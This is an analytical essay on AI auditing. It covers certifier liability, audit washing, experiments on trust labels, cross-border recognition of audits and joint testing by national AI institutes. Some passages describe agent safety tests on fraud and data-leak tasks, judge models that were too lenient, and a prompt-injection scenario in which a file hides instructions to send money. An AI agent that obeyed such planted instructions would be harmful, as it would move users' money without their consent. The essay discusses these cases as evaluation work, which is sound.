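People harmed by a system whose maker has gone bankrupt may seek compensation from the auditor. The litigation over breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) is a better test of this than any AI case. PIP had filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel, and it collapsed in 2010 after the fraud came to light. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received its implants. The German company TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's quality system as its notified body.

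Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her implants removed in 2012, sued TÜV for €40,000. TÜV made eight visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008, all announced. It never examined the company's business records or ordered tests on the implants. Schmitt argued that invoices and delivery notes would have revealed that PIP was using the wrong silicone.

In its 2017 judgment (C-219/15), the Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But if the body had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court held that notified bodies' work under the medical devices law is meant to protect patients, but left national law to decide whether a patient could claim damages for a notified body's failures. Schmitt then lost in Germany's Federal Court of Justice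 because nothing in the case showed that TÜV had such evidence. In 2020 the same German court ruled in a health insurer's case that a notified body's duties do protect patients, so a negligent body can be liable to them.

French courts disagreed about whether TÜV was liable. In 2013, a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable to more than 1,600 women. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that judgment in 2015, finding that TÜV had met its obligations. France's highest civil court overturned that ruling in 2018, and in 2021 the Paris appeal court found that TÜV had been negligent. In a separate case in 2017, a Toulon court ordered TÜV to pay about 20,000 women €3,000 each while the courts assessed their claims.

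A certifier can therefore owe a duty to people who never hired it or read its certificate, but the duty may be narrow. An auditor that follows an undemanding procedure and notices nothing is in a better legal position than one that finds a warning sign and ignores it, which could discourage auditors from looking closely. EU law now addresses part of this problem by requiring notified bodies to visit makers of such devices unannounced at least once every five years. The AI Act requires periodic audits when a notified body certifies a provider's quality system, but it does not expressly require unannounced visits. It also requires most notified bodies to carry liability insurance.

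American law may offer less to people whose losses are only financial. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), the California Supreme Court held that a financial auditor owes an ordinary duty of care only to its client, although some intended readers can sue over negligent false statements. The court feared liability far out of proportion to an auditor's fault, and thought investors could protect themselves by doing their own research or paying for their own audit. That reasoning fits a retailer choosing a hiring tool but hardly fits a rejected applicant, who cannot commission an audit of every employer's software and may never learn that an audit exists.

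Courts can reach a different result when someone is physically injured. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman was injured when she slipped in new shoes that had been advertised with *Good Housekeeping*'s seal of approval. A California appeal court allowed her to sue the magazine's publisher, reasoning that it had invited buyers to rely on its judgement and so had to take reasonable care in giving it. A firm that sells a safety seal for AI agents could face the same argument if a certified agent injured someone who had relied on the seal.

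Liability also depends on the audit's scope. In 2018 an Ontario appeal court upheld the dismissal of a claim by victims of the Rana Plaza collapse against Bureau Veritas, an inspection firm that had audited factories in the building but had not been hired to inspect its structure. Auditors need some protection like this, because nobody could insure a firm against every fault it had not been hired to look for. But the protection also makes narrow audits, which are already cheaper for the client, safer for the auditor. Courts could reduce the incentive to keep audits narrow by holding auditors to what their seals and public summaries lead people to believe.

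### Why a court may reject an audit that a regulator accepted

New York's rules allow an employer to publish an audit that pools data from several employers. Suppose the retailer relies on one that covers ten employers.

| | Men advanced | Women advanced | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| The retailer | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Nine other employers | 450 of 900 | 450 of 900 | 1.00 |
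| All ten, as the audit reports | 500 of 1,000 | 480 of 1,000 | 0.96 |

The city could accept this audit, and its ratio of 0.96 would be correct. But a court hearing a claim against the retailer should give the audit little weight, because the claim concerns the 100 women who applied there.

Even an audit of the right employer can measure an outcome that doesn't settle the legal claim. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency used a written test to screen candidates for promotion. About 54 per cent of the Black candidates and 80 per cent of the white candidates passed. The agency then promoted 23 per cent of all the Black candidates and 14 per cent of all the white candidates, so an audit of the final results would have found no disadvantage to Black candidates. The US Supreme Court held that these results were no defence to a claim about the test, because the law protects each person's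 opportunity to compete and not just the group's overall promotion rate.

A court also hears from a claimant who has a strong reason to find fault with the audit. The claimant's lawyer can ask why the auditor did not report the retailer's figures separately, and another expert can recalculate them. A regulator may have nobody to challenge the audit in this way. New York's regulator missed most of the potential violations that the state Comptroller's staff later found at the same companies.

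The burden of proof can decide a case in which nobody knows how well the system works. Loomis had to show that the use of a secret score violated his rights, and he lost. In the SyRI case, the state had to justify its intrusion on people's privacy, and it could not do so without revealing more about the system. A regulator deciding only whether to open an investigation can reasonably act on weaker evidence than either court needed.

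A company can win in court without anyone having established whether its tools are biased, so a win is not equivalent to a favourable audit. In *Mobley*, for example, the court may break up the age collective if the plaintiffs cannot show in March that Workday's tools scored the people in it.

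## Whether audits change public trust

Most people who deal with an audited system will never read the audit report. A job applicant might see only an "independently audited" badge on a retailer's careers page. Researchers have tested whether such badges make people trust AI systems more. The results are mixed, and they come from hypothetical situations in which participants had nothing at stake.

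### Trust and whether it is deserved

An applicant who trusts a hiring tool is willing to let it judge her application. If she trusts the auditor, she expects the auditor to have tested the tool properly and reported the results honestly. Neither kind of trust improves the tool, and she can have one without the other. For example, she may trust the auditor but object to any software judging people.

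How much an audit badge should raise confidence in a hiring tool depends on how often the auditor approves unsound tools. Suppose 60 of 100 hiring tools are sound, and a strict auditor approves 54 of them along with 12 of the 40 unsound ones. Of the 66 tools with a badge, 82 per cent are sound, so the badge should raise confidence from 60 to 82 per cent. A lenient auditor's badge could look identical, but if that auditor approves the same 54 sound tools and 32 of the unsound ones, the badge should raise confidence only to 63 per cent.

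The experiments below mostly used invented products that nobody had audited, so they can show that a label raises trust but not that the trust is justified.

### Experiments with labels

*Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023) reports a survey of 302 people who matched the Swiss population in age and gender. Each rated how much they trusted an AI system, and how willing they were to use it, in a high-stakes situation, such as a medical diagnosis or a job application, and in a low-stakes one, such as choosing music. They then learned about the Digital Trust Label, a real Swiss label that companies can get after an outside audit against 35 criteria, and rated the same systems again as if they had it. On a scale from 0 to 100, average trust rose from 49 to 58 in the high-stakes situations and from 67 to 73 in the low-stakes ones. Stated willingness to use the systems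 rose by about 8 and 5 points, respectively.

The survey had no comparison group that rated the systems twice without seeing a label, so some of the increase may have come from participants guessing what the researchers hoped to find. The foundation that owns the label also paid a small part of the survey's cost but had no role in the research.

Random assignment avoids the first problem. In three experiments, de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (*Beyond Black Boxes*, 2026) described fictional AI systems, such as MyJob, which decides which applicants get an interview. Only some participants saw a "trustworthy AI" label. The detailed version of the label also listed seven principles of trustworthy AI. The table shows how much higher the average ratings were with a label, on scales from 1 to 7.

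| Experiment | Participants | Trust in the system's competence | Intention to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, simple label | 128, recruited through social media and messages | +0.95 | +1.10 |
| Second, simple label | 232 across three groups, recruited the same way | +2.06 | +2.21 |
| Second, detailed label | As above | +2.63 | +2.46 |
| Third, detailed label | 846, chosen to resemble the UK population | +0.79 | +0.64 |

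The third experiment is the best guide to the general public, and it found the smallest effects. Even these may be overestimates, because the comparison group read that the system "has not received a certification label", and most real products without a label don't mention that they lack one.

The third experiment also found that labels can harm unlabelled competitors. Participants who had rated a labelled system gave a second system without a label 3.92 for competence, compared with 4.21 from people who had seen no label. Whether that drop is fair depends on why the label is missing. If all 100 hiring tools in the earlier example had applied to the strict auditor, only 6 of the 34 without a badge would be sound. But if another 200 tools of the same average quality had never applied, 126 of the 234 without a badge (54 per cent) would be sound. An applicant should then be only slightly more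 wary of an unlabelled tool than if no badges existed.

A graded label would remove some of this ambiguity. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 German speakers fictional smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a traffic-light label. Trust, stated intention to use the products and the extra price people said they would pay all rose with the grade. Participants rated products without a label about the same as those with a yellow one, so they assumed a middling grade when they saw no label. A company whose product would earn a red label therefore does better by showing none, so graded labels would have to be compulsory to warn anyone.

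### Experiments in which labels made little difference

In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people in Germany to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser invest some of it. The adviser was a human or one of three versions of a program called FinBot. One version had a certificate from TÜV, which Germans know from car inspections. Another had passed formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program behaves as specified for every possible input. The third had neither.

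| Adviser | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average imaginary investment |
|---|---|---|
| FinBot, no quality check | 3.16 | €51,673 |
| FinBot, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 |
| FinBot, formally verified | 3.04 | €56,020 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | €59,696 |

The differences between the three versions of FinBot were small enough to be due to chance. Tausch and colleagues see a hint of an effect in the median investment, which was €65,000 for the verified version and €50,000 for the other two, but a test suited to such uneven data also found no significant difference. People felt they understood the verified FinBot better than the unchecked one, which is slightly worrying because few of them could have followed the proof.

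The results probably differ partly because participants read different things about the labels. People who saw MyJob's label in the third experiment read that a panel of experts had verified that the system met certain criteria. People who saw FinBot's certificate read that it "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly". Perhaps a label loses most of its effect when people are also told its limits. Nobody has tested this directly by showing the same certificate with and without the warning, which would be a cheap and useful experiment.

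None of these studies measured real behaviour. The FinBot experiment came closest, but trust explained only about a quarter of the variation in how much people invested. A rise in stated trust is therefore fairly weak evidence of what people would do with their own money or job applications.

### The Melbourne and KPMG survey

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*. The University of Melbourne ran the survey, and KPMG, which sells assurance, helped fund it. Seventy-four per cent of respondents agreed they would be more willing to trust an AI system if an independent third party had assured it.

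KPMG could quote that figure to clients, but the funding is not much of a reason to doubt the ranking, because the figure was the lowest for any of the eight safeguards in the survey. The right to opt out of having one's data used scored 86 per cent, and monitoring for accuracy and letting a human override the system each scored 84. The question is a bigger problem, because respondents could easily agree that each safeguard would help, and large majorities did so for all eight. They did not have to choose between safeguards or say what they would pay for one.

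### Whom people believe

When Scharowski and colleagues asked who should award a label, 49 per cent of the answers named the government, 37 per cent a non-governmental organisation and only 5 per cent a company. In *How to Certify AI*, Kahdan, Stead and Salge (2024) found that, of the features they studied, the choice of certifying organisation did the most to make an AI system seem trustworthy. The criteria and the frequency of certification had a moderate effect, and self-certification had almost none.

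When the risks were high, participants also found certification of the AI application itself more convincing than certification of the company's management. This preference was sound because an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the management system but largely not the model's performance.

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not raise trust in AI systems, except among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. A seal from an unknown audit firm may therefore do little to raise trust, even if the firm's work is good.

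The Melbourne survey gives some idea of which institutions the public might more readily trust to audit AI, although it asked about confidence in them to develop and use AI in the public's interest, not audit it. Between 78 and 88 per cent of people had at least moderate confidence in universities and healthcare institutions. In advanced economies, the figure was 64 per cent for big technology companies, 60 per cent for other commercial organisations and 58 per cent for governments. The survey did not ask about campaign groups.

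Governments came last in those countries but first in the Swiss survey. People may reasonably want a government to inspect AI without trusting it to build any. At least half of respondents in the United States, Italy and Japan lacked confidence in their government's use of AI, while most in Norway and Singapore had it. A government seal that reassures Norwegians might therefore reassure few Americans. Universities look like promising auditors on these figures, but some would lose their advantage if the public learned that they depended on AI companies for research money.

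### After an audited system fails

There is no good evidence on what happens to public trust when a real audited AI system fails. The FinBot experiment offers a partial substitute. Half the participants read that their adviser had lost 3 per cent a year for five years, and half that it had gained 10 per cent. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the adviser's dependability at 3.42 after a loss and 4.91 after a gain, although the text they read attributed the result partly to the market. The outcome affected participants' opinions far more than the certificate had.

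Tausch and colleagues expected certified and verified advisers to lose more trust after a failure, because people would feel let down, but they found no clear sign of this. However, only 60 to 73 people in each group read about a loss, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. In contrast, OwnYourAI summarises research suggesting that unreliable performance violates people's expectations more when a system is certified, which indirectly lowers trust further. This is weak support for the claim because OwnYourAI is an AI vendor summarising the research.

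A bad investment also doesn't show that the auditor was wrong. News that a certified hiring tool had rejected women unfairly for two years would be a much harder test of trust, because people would have reason to doubt the auditor's other certificates. Researchers could prepare for such a case by regularly surveying public trust in particular certifiers, so that they have a baseline when one fails.

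### Involving the people affected

Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, recommend directly involving the people whom AI systems are most likely to harm in audits. They also want companies to tell people when an algorithm makes decisions about them, since someone who doesn't know that a tool scored them can hardly help audit it.

The best argument for involving affected people in audits is that they may notice harms the auditor has not thought to measure. A vendor might test its hiring tool for differences by sex and ethnicity, while rejected applicants suspect that it marks down career breaks or foreign qualifications. Affected people could also help interpret the results, for example by asking whether the women who got interviews also got jobs.

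People may also understand the criteria differently from the experts who wrote them. Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people about the Digital Trust Label. The label's definition of "security" covered what 11 of them had in mind, but its definition of "fair user interaction" did so for only two. Even if an auditor checked that criterion correctly, the label could still mislead most of the people who see it.

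The main objection to participation is that it can be nominal. A vendor could choose its criteria, invite six applicants to a workshop, change nothing and report that it had "consulted the community". The audit would look more legitimate without being any better. Affected people also disagree, as defendants and victims may over COMPAS, so whoever picks the participants can influence the result.

Consultation would be harder to treat as a token exercise if participants had specific powers. They could have the right to propose criteria that the auditor must either test or publicly decline with reasons, and to publish a dissent alongside the report. Readers could then see whether the consultation had changed anything. This would slow audits down and would require someone other than the vendor to choose the participants and pay them for their time. It seems worth the trouble for hiring, credit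 and welfare systems, where the people who could be harmed are fairly easy to identify. It is less clear how it would work for a general-purpose model that almost anyone might use.

### Audit washing

Audit washing means presenting a narrow favourable result as general approval. Suppose the vendor pays only for the test that puts men's and women's names on identical CVs. The hiring tool passes, and the vendor advertises it as "independently audited for bias". This is true but omits the tool's impact ratio of 0.6. In New York, one auditor said that tools had "passed" even when most applicants had not stated their race or sex.

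The practice is easy because the word "audit" is used so loosely. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* points out that laws and policies use it both for a company's assessment of itself and for a rigorous review by independent experts with access to the data. Most people don't know enough to tell the difference. In the Melbourne survey, 83 per cent of respondents did not know of any law or policy on AI in their own country.

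Readers can also draw too broad a conclusion even when the company does nothing to encourage it. Tausch and colleagues cite a 1999 study of WebTrust, an accountants' seal for online shops that covered business practices and security. Shoppers who saw the seal also expected better products.

The usual remedy is disclosure. The German Marshall Fund wants audit rules to specify who does the audit, what they examine, why and how. Diakopoulos adds that in a strong audit, the auditor makes clear which questions were not asked, what thresholds were used and where the data was limited. Costanza-Chock and colleagues want the law to require disclosure of the main findings so that other experts can review them. California's AB 1405 will require auditors to report gaps of the kind Diakopoulos describes, but nobody has to publish the reports.

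For the hiring tool, three sentences beside the badge would be enough: "The vendor paid for this audit of version 4 in March. Changing the applicant's name from a man's to a woman's did not change the score. The auditor did not check who was interviewed."

Disclosure can fail if the company chooses what to disclose. In the second MyJob experiment, the label that listed seven principles raised trust more than the simple label, although the list contained no evidence about the system. Many people will not read the text, and one of the Swiss interviewees dismissed the label's criteria as "beautiful words, but all blah blah blah". A rule should therefore require the badge itself to show the result and the most important omission, and to link to the full report for journalists, competitors and regulators.

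Companies would probably resist, because a badge that states its limits may be worth less to them, as FinBot's certificate suggests. A voluntary rule would then fail, since a company could choose a certifier that allowed a vaguer badge. Consumer protection agencies could instead treat a badge with no stated scope as misleading advertising, much as the FTC acted against TRUSTe for misrepresenting its reviews.

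## When one authority accepts another's audit

The badge on a retailer's careers page may come from an audit in another country. Suppose a vendor in Boston sells the hiring tool to a German retailer. The retailer has never heard of the vendor's certifier, and a German regulator may have to decide whether the certificate has any standing under European law.

### How a certificate travels

An American certification firm has given the vendor an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which covers how the vendor manages AI. ANAB, a US accreditation body, has found the firm competent to do such audits. ANAB belongs to an agreement under which accreditation bodies around the world treat each other's accreditations as equivalent to their own. The German retailer can therefore treat the certificate much as if it came from a firm with German accreditation.

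One organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, has managed these agreements since January 2026. It combines two older bodies, the International Accreditation Forum and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation, according to ANAB's *Global Accreditation Cooperation*. UKAS, the British accreditation body, gives the principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere" in *Celebrating the launch of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* (2026). According to IAAC, the accreditation group for the Americas, a national body must first pass an evaluation by a regional group and is then evaluated again every four years. A body joins only for particular fields, so the retailer should check that ANAB's membership covers AI management systems.

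Everyone in this chain checks the competence of the organisation below, which is good for keeping out incompetent firms but poor at catching a competent firm's mistakes. ANAB's assessors may watch the certification firm audit a few clients, but probably not this vendor, and the people who evaluate ANAB are even less likely to see the vendor's files. If the firm's auditor overlooked a missing approval, nobody in Germany would know.

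### What a foreign regulator must accept

The agreement binds accreditation bodies but not governments. Within the EU, however, a 2008 regulation requires national authorities to accept certificates from firms accredited in another member state, if the accreditation body has passed peer evaluation. If the vendor had used an Irish firm with Irish accreditation, the German regulator would have to accept that the vendor's management system met ISO/IEC 42001. The regulator may also accept the American certificate, but it doesn't have to.

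Neither certificate would show that the hiring tool complies with the AI Act, because ISO/IEC 42001 is not one of the Act's harmonised standards. The vendor would still have to carry out its own conformity assessment, and the regulator could still order the tool off the market.

Governments that "recognise" foreign audits can mean quite different things by it.

| What an authority accepts | Example | What it still decides |
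|---|---|---|
| Test data | A German regulator uses an American laboratory's selection rates of 20 per cent for men and 12 per cent for women | Whether an impact ratio of 0.6 is acceptable |
| An assessment body | The EU lets a Canadian firm assess facial recognition systems under the AI Act | The rules the firm applies, and whether it may continue |
| A legal conclusion | Australia lets businesses sell most goods that they could lawfully sell in New Zealand | Which goods to exempt |

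A regulator can most easily justify accepting another country's test data, because it keeps control over the criteria. Accepting that country's legal conclusion requires much more trust, because the other country can then change what reaches the regulator's market by changing its own law.

Article 39 of the AI Act allows the EU to recognise assessment bodies in countries with which it has an agreement, so that they can do the work of notified bodies. The EU already has recognition agreements with countries such as Japan and Australia, but they were written long before the Act, for goods such as telecoms equipment. A new agreement would mainly help makers of biometric systems and of products such as medical devices. It would not affect the hiring tool, because its vendor assesses it without an outside body.

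Recognition can also end for reasons unrelated to the quality of the assessments. In May 2021, during a dispute over a wider treaty, the EU declined to update its agreement with Switzerland on medical devices, and Swiss manufacturers lost their easy access to the EU market.

### American inspectors in China

A long dispute over company accounts shows what one country may require before it relies on another's auditors. Many Chinese companies sell shares on American exchanges, and firms in mainland China and Hong Kong audit their accounts. The PCAOB, the US body that inspects auditors, is supposed to inspect those firms. For years the Chinese authorities refused it adequate access, partly because of Chinese legal restrictions, and investors relied on audits that American inspectors could not check. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) called the lack of access a "significant current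 issue", according to The Accountant.

In 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, under which the SEC would delist companies whose auditors had not been inspected for three years in a row (Accounting Today, *PCAOB uncovers problems in first China and Hong Kong inspections*). In 2021 the PCAOB formally determined that it lacked access in mainland China and Hong Kong. Rappler (2023) reports that about 200 companies faced possible delisting.

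The two sides reached an agreement in August 2022, after more than a decade of negotiations, but the PCAOB tested it before accepting that it had access. According to TMTPost, the PCAOB insisted on terms under which it chose the firms without consulting the Chinese government, and its inspectors saw complete audit papers, kept the information they needed, and questioned staff directly. More than 30 of its employees worked in Hong Kong from September to November, according to CFO Dive. The PCAOB announced "complete access" and withdrew its 2021 findings only in December, after this work, as Compliance Week's *PCAOB announces ‘complete access’ to audit papers of Chinese firms* reports. Congress shortened the delisting deadline that month, which kept up the pressure.

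The first inspections covered eight audits, four by KPMG Huazhen in mainland China and four by PwC in Hong Kong. Thomson Reuters reports that inspectors found serious deficiencies in all four of KPMG's and three of PwC's, meaning the auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions. Erica Williams, then the PCAOB's chair, said such high rates were not unexpected in a first inspection and matched those in other countries. Eight audits are too few to judge the whole market, but they show that serious deficiencies in accepted audits can go unnoticed when nobody inspects the auditor.

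Penalties followed in November 2023, when the PCAOB fined three China-based firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million, according to its *All International Updates*. In July 2025, the PCAOB revoked the registration of a Hong Kong firm over its audits of Luckin Coffee and two other companies, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025). Ho (2026) reports that the PCAOB revoked another Hong Kong firm's registration this July, in its first enforcement order since January.

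The agreement remains fragile. In February 2026 the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, told senators that new PCAOB members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement (Roland, *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*, 2026). In October the PCAOB's current chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, watched inspections in Shanghai and met senior Chinese officials in Beijing (China Economic Review, *US top auditor visits China for inspections*, 2026).

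The threat of delisting probably did the most to bring about the agreement, since years of talks without it had failed. The threat could equally have produced a worthless promise, but the trial inspections guarded against that. It also helped that the audit firms already had to follow American standards for these clients, so the two governments were arguing about access and did not have to agree on what a good audit was.

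The United States accepted the audit firms' work only on the condition that its own inspectors could check it. It never agreed to rely on the Chinese regulator's opinion of a firm, and it can declare the access inadequate again. An AI regulator with a large market could make a similar threat, but it would need criteria to apply and inspectors who could use the access.

### Joint tests by national institutes

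Ten government bodies that test AI belong to a network now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science: those of Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They have published three joint tests, from November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. The most recent concerned AI agents, and the United States did not take part in it.

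*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one half of the exercise. The institutes took tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information and translated them from English into eight other languages. Singapore ran two models as agents on the tasks. Two other models judged whether each agent had behaved safely, and people who knew the languages then made their own judgements.

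UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that one judging model's verdicts differed from the human annotators' in about 23 per cent of cases and the other's in about 28 per cent. The second figure is not surprising, because that model's developer claims support only for English. In most languages, the models were too lenient. The real disagreement may be higher, since the annotators could see the models' verdicts before giving their own.

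In the other half, teams from Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two models on the same cybersecurity tests. The teams started from the same settings and then varied them, for example by giving the agent more attempts. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process made almost no difference. On 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed, the agents ran into faults in the test environment, which a regulator that accepted the scores without the transcripts would not have known about. The tests may therefore have underestimated the agents' abilities.

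These exercises are useful preparation for recognising another authority's test data, but no authority has yet done so. The institutes mainly wanted to study methods, and they published the July 2025 results without naming the models, so no regulator could act on them. In 2026 the network completed its first guidance for outside evaluators, which should make evaluations easier to compare, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance covers matters such as choosing benchmarks, recording settings and keeping logs, but it does not oblige any member to accept another's results. Members also have national aims. The American institute, for example, will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network (NIST, 2026).

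### Vietnam, South Korea and the Paris Call

Countries are meanwhile creating new checks with little coordination. Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, requires a conformity assessment for high-risk systems. If a system is on a government list, an outside body that Vietnam has registered or recognised must certify it before use. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies only to make an effort to get "high-impact" systems certified. It favours certified products in public purchasing but does not require an outside audit. The Boston vendor could offer its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in both countries as evidence of good management, but neither law makes the certificate a general substitute for its own checks.

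The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November 2026, is the most recent attempt at a common approach. Its signatories promise a shared framework for evaluating frontier models, with common technical standards and methods. They also agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository.

Official lists of the declaration's signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the company Sakana AI. The Canadian page describes the declaration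 as open to new endorsements, which may explain the extra countries. The texts also differ slightly. The Dutch version and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include verification among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian version does not.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration. It sets no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA considers it too weak. Developers promise to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The text also refers to safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", so each government can keep its own. No government has to accept another's evaluation. The promise to publish findings in one format is still useful, because a government cannot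 rely on foreign test data that it cannot compare with its own.

### One audit for Illinois, California and New York

The same problem exists on a smaller scale within the United States. Illinois, California and New York all regulate frontier developers, but only Illinois requires an audit. One auditor could gather evidence relevant to all three laws, but could not give a single verdict that covers all three.

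Suppose a developer discovers a serious incident and reports it to California, Illinois and New York five days later. It has met California's 15-day deadline but missed the 72-hour deadline in the other two states. A log showing when the company discovered and reported the incident would be enough to check compliance in all three. An audit report saying only that the company "complied with state law" would be wrong in Illinois and New York. The compulsory Illinois audit does not cover incident reporting, so to have the dates audited, the developer would have to pay for a wider audit than Illinois requires.

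The auditor would have to follow the strictest rule on each point. It could have no financial interest in the developer, as Illinois requires. If the audit covers controls required by Californian law, the auditor would also have to register in California once the state's scheme opens. Illinois would require the report to include the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest, and California would require a list of matters the auditor could not assess. This seems manageable, especially since California's SB 813 already favours accepting reports from other jurisdictions.

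A shared frontier audit would not help a developer comply with New York City's hiring law, because the audit would contain no selection rates. A developer that used a covered tool to screen its own job applicants would need a separate bias audit.

Congress could impose a single audit by pre-empting (overriding) state law. The effect would depend on the wording. If Congress set only a minimum, Illinois could keep its rules and accept a sufficiently strict federal audit in place of its own, as its law already allows. If Congress barred states from regulating the subject, Illinois would lose its audit and the duty to publish the report, even if the federal law required nothing similar. The voluntary White House accord is not a law, so it cannot set a binding minimum or bar state regulation.

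Pre-emption would save developers money, but states could not withdraw from it as they could from an agreement to recognise federal audits. The PCAOB can threaten to reverse its decision on China, which gives the Chinese authorities a reason to keep cooperating. Under pre-emption, Illinois could not threaten to stop accepting federal audits if they turned out to be superficial.

### The case for a shared audit

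Separate audits repeat a lot of work. Suppose an audit takes 30 person-months, of which 21 go on interviews, documents and tests that every jurisdiction wants, and nine on questions specific to one jurisdiction. Five separate audits take 150 person-months. If one team gathers the common evidence and then answers each jurisdiction's questions, the total is

21 + (5 × 9) = 66 person-months

The saving matters in a field with only a few hundred specialists. A shared audit also means that fewer outsiders handle secret material.

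Accepting another authority's audit also makes models easier to compare. If five countries test a model with different prompts and settings, their scores may differ even if the model behaves identically in all five. UK AISI reports that earlier joint exercises showed that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes". A buyer choosing between two models would learn more from one common test than from ten incompatible ones.

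### The case for several audits

A shared audit also spreads its mistakes to everyone who relies on it. Suppose any single audit has a 20 per cent chance of missing a dangerous fault. If three audits are fully independent, the chance that all of them miss it is

0.2³ = 0.8 per cent

Now suppose that half of that 20 per cent comes from a flaw in a method that all three auditors use, such as a judging model that is too lenient. When the flaw hides the fault, everyone misses it. Otherwise each auditor misses it about 11 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all three miss it is then

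0.1 + 0.9 × 0.11³ ≈ 10 per cent

More audits of the same kind could never bring the figure below 10 per cent, so three signed reports would look much more reassuring than they should. Auditors at different firms can make the same mistake. Several did under the Digital Services Act when they followed an industry group's advice and gave no conclusion on duties that were under investigation.

More audits also produce more false alarms. If each audit wrongly reports a fault in a sound system 5 per cent of the time, three independent audits have a 14 per cent chance of producing at least one false report. Someone then has to investigate why the audits disagree, which takes time, but people often discover faulty tests this way.

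Shared methods may work worst for countries that had little part in designing them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined what each institute did in the three joint tests. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing results. In July 2025, the automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India is not a member of the network, and Kenya, its only African member, translated and annotated tasks but has no documented role in running models. The people most likely to notice a bad judgement in Kiswahili had little control over the automated judge, though Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove the division of work caused the errors.

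Countries may also disagree about what the test should reward. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a file that contains hidden instructions to send money to a stranger. An agent that refuses the whole request sends no money, but it fails under the joint test's rules because the user's request was harmless. A banking regulator might prefer that refusal, while a regulator of office software might not. Both could use the same transcripts, but they should not have to accept the same pass rate.

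Choosing the tasks also involves value judgments. Kenya wrote ten of the 79 fraud tasks in the English dataset, on subjects such as phishing and impersonation. Its tasks brought local concerns into the test, but Kenya still had to rely on a scoring system designed elsewhere.

The best compromise is for authorities to share as much evidence as possible and each draw their own conclusion. They should also pay for some independent tests that use different methods, especially where a missed fault could be catastrophic. For a minor question, such as whether a company sent its notices on time, one good audit is probably enough.

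Poorer countries may struggle to check foreign audits. Adan and colleagues also studied 12 AI evaluation projects concerning Africa and rated only two as highly independent. In both, African teams designed the evaluation and controlled the computers and funding it needed. The researchers concede that the link between resources and independence is partly a matter of definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. But one of the two, a South African project called SAfriSenti, used a university's own hardware, some rented computing and volunteer annotators. A country can check a foreign audit in its own languages without a large institute, as long as it has access to the model.
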